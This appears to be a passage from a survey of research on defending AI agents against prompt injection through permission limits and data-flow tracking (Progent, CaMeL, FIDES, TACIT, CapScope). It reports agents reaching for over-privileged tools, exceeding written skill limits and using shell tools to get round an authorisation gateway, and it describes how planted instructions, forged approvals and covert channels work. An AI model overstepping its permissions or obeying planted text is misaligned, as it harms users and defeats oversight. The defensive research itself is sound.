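Under Progent, the model can still see a tool it may not use. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, instead hide each risky tool until the task requires it and someone or something has authorised its use. ("Capability" in their title means an action open to the agent, not a security token.)

The method needs a description of every tool that lists the facts that must be true before the agent can use it, the facts that become true afterwards, its risk level, and any authorisation it requires. The user's request becomes a goal, such as "email sent". Software then finds a chain of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal, and shows the agent only what it needs for the next step.

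For the request "Reply to Dana's budget email and send it", the chain is to search, read, draft and send. The sending tool stays hidden until the software records that the recipient is confirmed. If the user asks only for a summary of Dana's email, the chain doesn't include sending, so the tool stays hidden.

Sometimes more than one chain reaches the goal. The software gives each chain a score and chooses the lowest:

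score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator sets λ according to how much extra work is worth doing to avoid risk. A single step with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, while three low-risk steps score 3, so the software chooses the safer chain when λ is above 0.5.

A low λ can leave the agent stuck, but it does not make the agent unsafe in this scheme, because unauthorised tools stay hidden anyway. In Iyer and Babu's tests with a λ of 0.5, the software selected risky shortcuts but then kept them hidden, and half of the tasks that required an authorised risky action failed. With a λ of 2, all of those tasks succeeded.

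Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own benchmark of 100 tools and 182 tasks. Their first agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With all the tools visible, every attack succeeded. When the software showed only the next tools in the shortest chain, without considering risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. The full method reduced this to zero without lowering the share of tasks completed.

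They then replaced the program with seven language models and again got 25% and zero for every model. Models this different are unlikely to resist attacks equally well, so the experimental design probably determined the result. Where the interface allowed it, the researchers forced the model to call a tool at each step, and the software gave it few tools to choose from. The experiment confirms that an agent cannot call a tool that the system has withheld, but it shows little about how the models would behave if they could choose freely.

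The method also relies on attackers being unable to forge an authorisation, and Iyer and Babu show that the protection collapses if planted text can forge one. Their own benchmark comes close to this, because the tool that reads an email also records the approval to delete it. They require such approvals to come from verified metadata or an explicit user action. If the approval came from the email's text, the sender could authorise the deletion.

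### A matched comparison and a hijacked agent

Inventors usually test their defenses under conditions they choose themselves, so comparisons under matched conditions are valuable. Muruaga compared his scheme, which forbids certain combinations of actions, with an older version of Progent that used hand-written policies and lacked the check on expansions. He tested both on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no attack succeeded against either. The table shows their utility under attack in the two workplaces for which he reports figures, alongside the results without restrictions.

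| System | Banking | Office workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 68.8% | 96.2% |
| Progent | 59.7% | 88.5% |
| Muruaga's scheme, with simulated approvals | 58.8% | 86.7% |

Weighted by the number of cases, Progent's lead was 1.6 percentage points. Muruaga had decided beforehand to treat any gap of up to two points as a tie. Both systems differed from the unrestricted agent by roughly 8 to 10 points. Muruaga's scheme also benefited from a simulated person who approved high-impact actions. When the software refused those actions instead, its utility fell to 50.0% in banking and 81.5% in the workspace.

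Muruaga designed one of the two systems and ran both, so an independent repeat would be useful. The absence of successful attacks is also hard to interpret, because a model that ignored the planted text would produce the same result without any rules.

Another of his experiments avoids this difficulty by taking the choice away from the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, software inserted the attacker's calls directly, as though the attacker had taken full control. Across 609 cases, the results depended on what the attacker wanted:

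- Attempts to send out data or money had succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without restrictions, depending on the workplace. None succeeded with his scheme in place.
- The success rate for destructive actions, such as deleting files, fell from 38.6% to 4.0%.
- The success rate for manipulation, such as adding false calendar events or altering scheduled payments, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the restrictions. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same general type as the user's task. For instance, if a task required the agent to write data, the restrictions might also let the attacker create a calendar event. The other four attacks deleted files, which the restrictions allowed because the list of forbidden pairs didn't include reading followed by deleting.

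This result is better evidence about the restrictions than an ordinary benchmark score, because it hardly depends on how well the model resists persuasion. However, the inserted calls followed a fixed script, whereas a real attacker who controlled the agent could see which calls failed and try others.

### Newer models and a familiar attack

The measured benefit of a restriction depends on how often attacks succeed without it. Progent lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. A drop that large is impossible if a newer model already resists the attack, but the rules can still block legitimate work.

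*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, July 2026) tested a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and checks who is making a request and whether the rules permit it. The test used AgentDojo's banking tasks and two current models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The most important rule allowed payments only to known payees. The attack was the benchmark's standard one, a planted message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's.

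With no defense, the attack failed in all 20 cases against both models, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent. It cut benign utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway did more harm than good for Fable 5 on these tasks. A firm that pays new suppliers every week would have the same problem unless it could quickly add them to the list of approved payees.

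The sample is too small to give precise rates. Each condition had only 20 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal, and one blocked payment could lower the score by 20 percentage points only if the runs without attacks covered very few tasks, perhaps five. Zero successes in 20 attempts also doesn't show that the attack's true success rate is near zero. If the attack worked 14% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance that 20 independent attempts all failed (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

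In the runs with the gateway, the two models made a total of seven calls that served the attacker, including two attempts to change a password, which suggests that they had not become immune. The gateway blocked all seven. Fable 5 also completed none of the user's tasks while under attack, with or without the gateway, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would have succeeded every time. Restricting tool calls does not prevent this.

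Models did much worse against other attacks, so resisting one well-known attack is weak evidence of how a model will handle another. Kodathala gave 15 models eight scenarios based on an earlier study of live agents, such as a stranger claiming the owner's authority. He ran each scenario five times and counted a failure if the model made the dangerous call even once. Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios, but Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused in only four. Length also mattered for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ignored an instruction hidden in a log of about 500 tokens (word fragments) but tried to follow it when the log was 4,000 tokens or longer.

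### Attackers who rewrite their instructions

Another weakness of a benchmark with a fixed attack is that a defense can do well by recognising the attack's wording. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by letting a language model revise the planted text based on which versions had worked. They tested ten defenses on AgentDojo and a related benchmark.

When the agent ran GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the revised ones succeeded. Against another filter, DataFilter, revision raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4%. Five of the defenses had kept the fixed attacks' success rate close to zero. Revising the attacks restored their success against all of these except Progent. Rewording an instruction may disguise it from a filter that reads text, but it does not change whether a payment matches a rule. The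 attacker can still try to influence the model that writes the rules.

Revised attacks succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini in these tests, well above the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues reported with the larger GPT-4o. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one cause. Ma and colleagues also found that Progent reduced benign utility by up to 7 percentage points, while PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, cut it by between a quarter and a half. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, gave the best protection overall but reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

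These results complicate the argument that better models make restrictions unnecessary. Without any defense, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, which left almost nothing for rules on tool calls to prevent. But testing with that attack alone underestimates what a determined attacker could do, and therefore what the rules could prevent. It is unclear by how much, because the attackers in *AutoDojo* had only six rounds of revision and saw only whether each attempt worked.

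The user's request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups:

- The user specifies everything, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street".
- The user names the action but leaves some details to a document, as in "Pay the bill" in a certain file.
- The user leaves the action itself to outside material, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

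With no defense, the fixed attack against GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open. In the two groups where the user named the action, it succeeded in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases. Filters did not remove the difference. Revised attacks got past PIGuard in 54.2% of cases with an open action and 17.3% of those with a fully specified request. If the agent is told to follow a to-do list, an attacker can add an item that doesn't need to look suspicious.

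Progent kept attack success at or below 11% in all three groups. Ma and colleagues explain that when the user leaves the action open, the policy often contains only tools that read data. This blocks the attacker's payment, but it also blocks a payment that belongs on the list, unless someone approves expanding the policy. Alice's email presents the same difficulty. Her request to post a summary and the stranger's request to forward the inbox both reach the agent as text in an email, and whoever approves new permissions has to tell them apart.

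### The limits of short simulated tasks

AgentDojo is a list of scenarios, with 27 attacker goals in its original version. A policy that blocks every unlisted call also stops harmful calls that no benchmark includes, so the tests may understate its benefit. They may also miss a harmful sequence of calls that the policy allows. A low attack success rate shows that the rules worked against the attacks someone thought to include, so completeness uncertainty remains.

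All of these attacks involve an outsider's instructions or false claims of authority. The experiments do not measure how often an agent deletes the wrong folder by mistake or pursues a goal of its own, although Muruaga's inserted calls show what the rules would do if a hijacked agent tried certain harmful actions. Because the benchmarks include attacks by design, their success rates do not measure how often a firm's own agent will face one.

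How much utility the rules remove depends just as much on the choice of tasks. AgentDojo has only 16 banking tasks, and a rule against new payees barely affects a household that pays the same few bills every month. Short tasks also give people little time to react to the rules. Over several months, staff might add the missing payees and recover the lost utility, or they might tire of blocked calls and allow payments to anyone.

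Finally, in a simulation, the agent can normally act only through the tools under test. When Kodathala instead connected his gateway to two existing agent products and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request to check.

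## Experiments with capabilities and tracked data

Checking each tool call separately misses some leaks, because an allowed call can carry data that should not leave, such as a bank statement quoted in an email to a known supplier. Sandboxes have the same weakness. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private file through a permitted file call and passes it to a language model in the cloud through a permitted network call. Neither step crosses the sandbox's boundary. Muruaga's forbidden pairs could stop such leaks, but they would also block harmless messages.

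Information-flow control is more selective. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may receive it, and checks the label when an action is about to use the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the software combines their labels. In the scheme of Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, if R(x) is the set of people who may read x and W(x) is the set who could have written it, a summary of x and y has the labels

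R = R(x) ∩ R(y) and W = W(x) ∪ W(y).

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. But anyone who could edit either file could have influenced the summary.

### Tracing one request through CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models to keep untrusted text away from the planning model. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps a label on every value. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, but the labels describe data and do not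 grant access to anything.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the budget, and adds that Bob's address is in the notes from Monday's meeting. The planning model, which has not seen the notes, might write this:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_second_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The interpreter then runs the program line by line:

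1. It opens the notes and labels the text with their origin.
2. The second model finds an address, and the interpreter gives the address the same origin as the notes.
3. The interpreter opens the budget and records who may read it, for example Bob and the finance team.
4. Before it sends the email, it checks whether the owner of the address is one of the budget's permitted readers. Bob is, so the email goes out.

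An instruction that an attacker has added to the notes, such as an order to forward the whole inbox, can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before anyone opened the notes. The attacker can still replace Bob's address with another one. The program would then run as written, but the check in step 4 would stop the email because the attacker is not a permitted reader of the budget.

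This check would not catch a colleague who is already allowed to read the budget and substitutes their own address for Bob's. No secret would leak, but Bob would not get his document. A stricter policy could require the address to come from a source that only the user can edit. That would also block the honest request, unless the user confirmed the address.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces, compared with 84% for an agent without defenses. Both agents used OpenAI's o3 model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) reported in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that none of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, and that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

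The loss of utility depends heavily on the model. Odersky and colleagues reproduce the developers' results for two other models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the travel agency, CaMeL completed 74.3% of tasks with o4-mini but only 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all four workplaces and both models, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded.

### Hiding untrusted text from the agent

CaMeL's planning model must write its program before it sees any data. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Labels alone don't work well in an ordinary agent, because one untrusted email in the conversation makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to a tool, or ask an isolated model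 to process it and have the answer stored in another variable.

Before each tool call, software can check two policies. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it and its details came from trusted data. The second allows information to be sent only to people who are allowed to read it. A designer can relax the first policy for particular details, for example by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient's address. Under that rule, FIDES would block the email to Bob if other people could edit the meeting notes.

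*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that also hides untrusted text but leaves more decisions to the user. A trusted agent sees only identifiers for this text, while an untrusted agent reads the text and can use only less sensitive tools and files. If the trusted agent tries to use a hidden value in a sensitive action, the software shows the user the value, its source and its intended use, and asks for approval. In Bob's case, the user would see the address and might notice that it was wrong.

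Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Office workspace | Travel agency | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

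Under attack, the agent without labels or checks carried out the attacker's goal in 152 cases. With the checks on, neither of the other two agents ever did so, according to the researchers' manual review. FIDES without its checks allowed 21 successful attacks, so hiding text prevented most attacks but not all.

Averaged over the four workplaces, utility fell from 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which better describes their results with a stronger model. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to query the isolated model. When the researchers turned off the policy checks, FIDES with o1 came within 6.3% of the utility of an ordinary o1 agent.

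Kim and colleagues found similar errors when they examined 108 tasks that an ordinary agent completed and theirs did not. In three-quarters of these tasks, the model had used an identifier incorrectly or asked the untrusted agent a badly formed question. Better models should fail fewer tasks for these reasons.

The researchers' main measure is the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack succeeding. On a modified AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this share rose from 12.4% for an ordinary agent to 61.9% with Prompt Flow Integrity. The researchers recorded no successful attacks, but they counted an attack as blocked whenever the software alerted the user. A user who approved every alert would have let some attacks through. The software raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for a system that asked before every tool call. It increased running time by 63% and token use by 91% on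 AgentDojo, and more than tripled both on a set of tasks that used a command shell.

These results do not show whether FIDES or Prompt Flow Integrity is better, because Kim and colleagues changed some of AgentDojo's tasks to include more untrusted sources and added attacks that give the agent false information but no instructions.

### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

Even a perfect model would not recover all of the lost utility. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if at least one sequence of tool calls and a final response solves it whatever the data contain. "Summarize my last three emails and send the summary to my manager" is data independent because the agent can read, summarise and send without knowing what the emails are about. A request to create a calendar event if the emails contain a meeting invitation is data dependent, because the agent cannot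 know whether to create the event until something reads the emails.

About 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data dependent, including 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. FIDES lost the most utility in banking and Slack, about 46 percentage points in each. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the policy forbids payments based on an untrusted file even if the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in it.

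Costa and colleagues propose letting a little untrusted information reach the agent. When the agent asks whether the emails contain an invitation, the isolated model reads them and may answer only "yes" or "no". An attacker can then influence the agent's plan by at most one bit. If the isolated model instead chooses from a list of eight permitted actions, the limit is three bits (log₂ 8 = 3). An attacker could use this influence to cause an unwanted calendar event but not to give the agent a new instruction. The researchers left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed them, so the tests do not measure how much utility the answers would recover.

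A list of permitted actions doesn't help when the user wants the agent to do whatever a document requires. Kim and colleagues give the example of finding a program's installation guide online and following it. Their system asks the user whether to trust the guide before the agent treats it as instructions. They acknowledge that users may lack the knowledge to decide, or may approve out of convenience. CaMeL also relies on the user's approval for such tasks, which Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest unsolved problem for this kind of defense.

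AgentDojo can also give an agent credit for a decision it made without the necessary information. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, so the agent saw only trusted details such as dates and amounts. The agent decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password, which completed the task without breaking the policy.

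### Checking code before it runs

CaMeL and FIDES track data while the agent works. Odersky and colleagues instead have the agent write programs in Scala and use its compiler to check each program before it runs. In their system, TACIT, capabilities are access tokens that appear in the program as ordinary values. The compiler works out which capabilities each part of a program can use and rejects a program that would use one it lacks.

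A function that cannot use any capabilities is called pure. It can calculate a result, but it cannot write to a file, send a message or do anything else outside the calculation. TACIT puts the contents of confidential files in a wrapper that only pure functions can open. The agent can write code that counts the words in a contract, but the compiler rejects code that copies the contract into a public file. The results also stay in the wrapper. If the agent prints one, the user sees the text but the agent sees only asterisks.

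Some jobs, such as summarising the contract, need a language model. For these, the agent's program sends the wrapped text to a separate model that the user trusts, which might run on the user's own computer. The result comes back wrapped, so the agent never reads the summary.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that two earlier systems, CaMeL and FIDES, rely on the planning model being trustworthy. For TACIT, Odersky and colleagues instead assume that the agent's model may be working for the attacker. Their method therefore covers leaks by an agent with a goal of its own as well as leaks caused by planted text.

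They tested the wrapper on a software project containing passwords and confidential documents. Each model faced 120 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted instruction, plus 11 direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything. Without it, Claude leaked secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax in 11. Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it. The wrapper may not have caused that difference, because without it Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

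Writing Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls had little effect on utility in two other benchmarks. Three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on customer service tasks, and MiniMax did 1.6 points worse at repairing software. But results on AgentDojo varied widely.

| Workplace | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
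| Office workspace | 81.4% | 52.9% | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| Travel agency | 74.3% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 64.3% |
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 40.0% |

Odersky and colleagues describe the utility of TACIT and CaMeL as comparable. With o4-mini, though, TACIT's completion rate was 28.5 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on the office tasks and 21 points lower on the Slack tasks. CaMeL scored very low on the travel tasks with Gemini, so it is hard to say which system is better overall.

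TACIT's guarantee depends on the compiler, on the library that controls access to files and networks, and on the trusted model. The underlying type system has computer-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that their restricted version of Scala has all the properties they need. They also recommend running TACIT in a sandbox, because the compiler cannot check what happens inside other programs the agent starts.

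### Separate permissions for each coding agent

Coding agents often divide a repair among several sub-agents. One may run the tests while another edits the source code. If they share the same permissions, the agent that runs the tests can also edit the code. An attacker could then plant a message in the test results that gets this agent to replace a security key, and the edit would look like part of an ordinary repair.

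*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system that gives each sub-agent its own permissions. Before any agent opens a file, a language model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the whole task will need. Software turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on the agents' permissions. When the main agent delegates a job, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, and the software grants only those within the limit. For example, a sub-agent that runs tests might be allowed to read files and start the test program, but not to change anything. If it follows a planted instruction to edit a file, the software blocks the edit.

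Bouras and colleagues call these permissions capabilities but acknowledge that CapScope is not a capability system in the strict sense. An agent still refers to a file by name, and the software looks up whether that agent may use it.

An experiment compared CapScope with three alternatives on five small Python repairs. The planted instructions asked for actions that might be legitimate in other projects, such as running one of the project's own utilities. Each system had 75 runs.

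| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of prohibited actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of prohibited actions hardly helped because it covered familiar dangers, such as deleting everything, while the attacks used ordinary project commands. The shared policy removed permissions that the task did not need. CapScope also withheld each remaining permission from agents that did not need it, and agents completed as many repairs under CapScope as under the shared policy.

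Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the planted instruction in 34 of the 75 runs. The software blocked most of these attempts, but the agents often repeated a blocked request, which probably explains some of the extra time. Two of the seven failed repairs happened because the first model had not predicted that the task would require editing the source code.

All three successful attacks came from a file of project instructions that the main agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence how the main agent describes a job, and so which permissions the sub-agent receives. The upper limit still applies, but an attack can succeed if it needs only permissions within that limit.

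The experiment used one model and very small projects. A larger repair might need permissions that are hard to predict from file names. CapScope also does not track data, so an agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy a secret from the first to the second.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Most of these experiments used attacks written before the defense existed. Narisetty and colleagues warn that such tests have been misleading before. Other researchers tested twelve defenses that try to detect planted instructions or train models to ignore them. In earlier reports, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defenses. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, more than 90% succeeded against most of the twelve.

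In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether the same would happen to a defense that checks actions. They tested Progent, which compares each tool call with a list of rules, by running part of AgentDojo three times with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Standard attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed against Progent succeeded in 2.6%. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

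This is encouraging but weak evidence. The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, so it may have been a poor attack. No attack succeeded in the office workspace even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the banking and Slack tasks. The authors work for a security company that builds products on the same principle, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. They compared CaMeL and FIDES without testing them, though CaMeL's good results against the revised attacks of Ma and colleagues partly fill that gap.

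### Harms that tracking data does not prevent

A label records where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email contains an instruction for the isolated model to produce an empty summary. FIDES sends the empty summary to the right person, because the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message. Requiring trusted text there would prevent this, but then the agent could not forward a summary of any outside email.

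The only attack that AgentDojo counted as a success against TACIT was of this kind. Someone had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews of the hotel the user wanted. The agent booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews, including the recommendation, in its answer. Odersky and colleagues blame the benchmark's scoring, since their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. But a user who trusted the planted review could still make a bad choice. CaMeL's developers explicitly say that their system is not meant to prevent this kind of harm.

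Secrets can also leak through an agent's choice of action. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that if the same sequence of tool calls runs on two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, the public data will still match afterward. The guarantee doesn't cover how the agent chose the sequence, and that choice may depend on a secret. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a supplier a standard thank-you note if a confidential audit finds no problems. The note contains nothing secret, but the supplier learns the audit's result by receiving it.

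Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks, because that would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent had read anything confidential. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind in their own system. TACIT does not prevent a program from revealing a secret by how long it takes to run, one of the covert channels Lampson described.

All of these protections also depend on correct labels. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This was a reasonable way to get a clear baseline, but it ensured that the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A firm has no list of where attacks could appear in its own data, so it can't be sure that its labels are complete. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with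 a missing label as trusted. Users can also introduce errors by pasting a stranger's text into a request, because the software then treats that text as the user's own words.

Labels do little to prevent ordinary mistakes. An assistant that deletes the wrong folder is acting on a trusted request and sending no data to anyone, so both of FIDES's policies would allow the deletion.

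## Experiments on choosing and approving permissions

Least privilege assumes that someone knows which permissions a task needs. Benchmark designers know because they wrote the tasks, but a firm with a new request has to guess the permissions or use a language model to choose them. Progent and CapScope both use a language model, and CapScope's sometimes left out a permission that the repair needed.

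If an agent lacks permissions its task needs, the restriction blocks legitimate work. If it holds permissions the task doesn't need, it can misuse them by mistake or by following a planted instruction. Either problem alone is easy to avoid, the first by granting every permission and the second by granting none. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging least-privilege systems by wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

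### Predicting permissions before the work starts

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict which file permissions an agent will need. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 test cases. In each, the model sees a task and the computer environment in which an agent will carry it out, then writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run.

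*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that frontier models wrote policies that left out access the task required and granted sensitive access unrelated to it. Making such policies stricter across the board would not fix them, because it would remove only some of the unneeded access and would block more work. The model needs to know more about the task, and some of that information becomes available only once the work is under way. For example, a test program may open a settings file that the user's request doesn't mention.

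### Choosing a skill and staying within it

Some agents choose permissions indirectly, by choosing a skill. A skill is a document that tells an agent how to do one kind of job, such as tidying a mailbox, and what it may do in that job. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick the narrowest skill that will do the job and then stay within it.

The researchers created 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and file management. Each had a privilege level from 0 (read-only) to 4 (bulk or administrative changes), but the models were not shown these levels. The broader options usually required the model to fill in fewer details, which made them the easier choice.

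In the first test, ten models read 600 requests and picked a skill for each from short descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best but still picked too broad a skill for 35.5% of requests. GPT-5.4 did worst, at 52.7%. The models picked a skill too narrow for the job in about 5% to 11% of cases.

In the second test, the models received the correct skill's full text and a list of every tool in that field, and named the tools they would use for 1,543 requests. Li and colleagues conclude that models almost never err on the side of caution. Their own figures do not support this for the second test, because their "fail rate" leaves out answers that chose too few tools. Subtraction recovers the missing share:

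| Model | Exactly the right tools | At least one extra tool | Too few tools | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.1% | 47.2% | 26.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 25.9% | 45.0% | 28.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7% | 47.8% | 28.1% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.4% | 47.9% | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 61.2% | 21.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% | 43.8% | 18.2% | 22.8% |

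Too much privilege is still the more common error, but permissions based on these answers would often have blocked the task. The table may understate the share of answers with a missing tool, because an answer that added one tool and omitted another counts only as having an extra tool. The scoring also exaggerates the danger of excess privilege, because Li and colleagues count any tool outside their reference set as over-privileged, even if it only reads data.

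The wording of a request strongly affected how often models failed in choosing a skill. Failures fell to between 3% and 17%, depending on the model, when the request made the necessary scope nearly explicit, and rose to between 75% and 87% when it hinted at a wider scope than the job needed. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, so the overall rates partly reflect how many they chose to make ambiguous. Their argument that ordinary requests are usually ambiguous is plausible, but they did not measure this.

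The second test is more worrying for anyone who relies on written limits, because the models often exceeded the skill's limits despite having them in plain language. Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce such limits.

### Reaching for a more powerful tool

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios, each with a request and six tools. Any of the tools could do the job alone, but three gave the agent more privilege than it needed. For example, an agent with a question about a calendar might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open email and files. Two language models and two human reviewers checked that the narrower tools were sufficient.

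The researchers then made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, and gave each agent up to five turns. Six of the eleven models used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The faults caused much of the escalation. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Switching may be reasonable, since an agent that has seen two tools fail can't know that the third would work, but a firm would probably still prefer it to retry or ask before using administrator access. Because a narrow tool was always enough, the scenarios couldn't detect an agent that was too cautious to use a privilege it needed.

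Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their use of over-privileged tools. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's use of them fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests seems to be a separate behaviour from choosing tools with limited privileges for legitimate tasks.

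Instructing models to prefer narrow tools, and to retry at the same level before escalating, worked somewhat better, but the effect weakened once the narrow tools began to fail. The largest improvement came from training on this behaviour. Yang and colleagues showed small models worked examples, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% of scenarios to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests changed little.

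Such training may not carry over to unfamiliar settings. Tu and Tu trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,500 simulated tasks that involved a command line and online services. On 500 new tasks built in a similar way, the model used excess authority in 0.79% of runs, down from 4.56% before training, and safely completed 98.5%, up from 64.4%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the best run reached 97.6% and the other two reached about 86%.

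On Yang and colleagues' scenarios, however, the trained model used an over-privileged tool 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% before training. After 400 more training tasks, half of them modelled on those scenarios, the rate fell to 38.1%, and an explicit least-privilege instruction lowered it to 26.7%. Tu and Tu recommend using this training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, not instead of them.

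### Removing a permission and running the task again

Taking a permission away is a more direct way to find out whether a task needs it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. An attacker can plant demands in such a file. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the file tells it to upload an archive to an outside machine. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to that machine.

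The test proceeds as follows:

1. A language model translates the file's demands into a list of permissions.
2. An agent does the developer's task in a sandbox that grants all of them, and ordinary tests check the resulting program.
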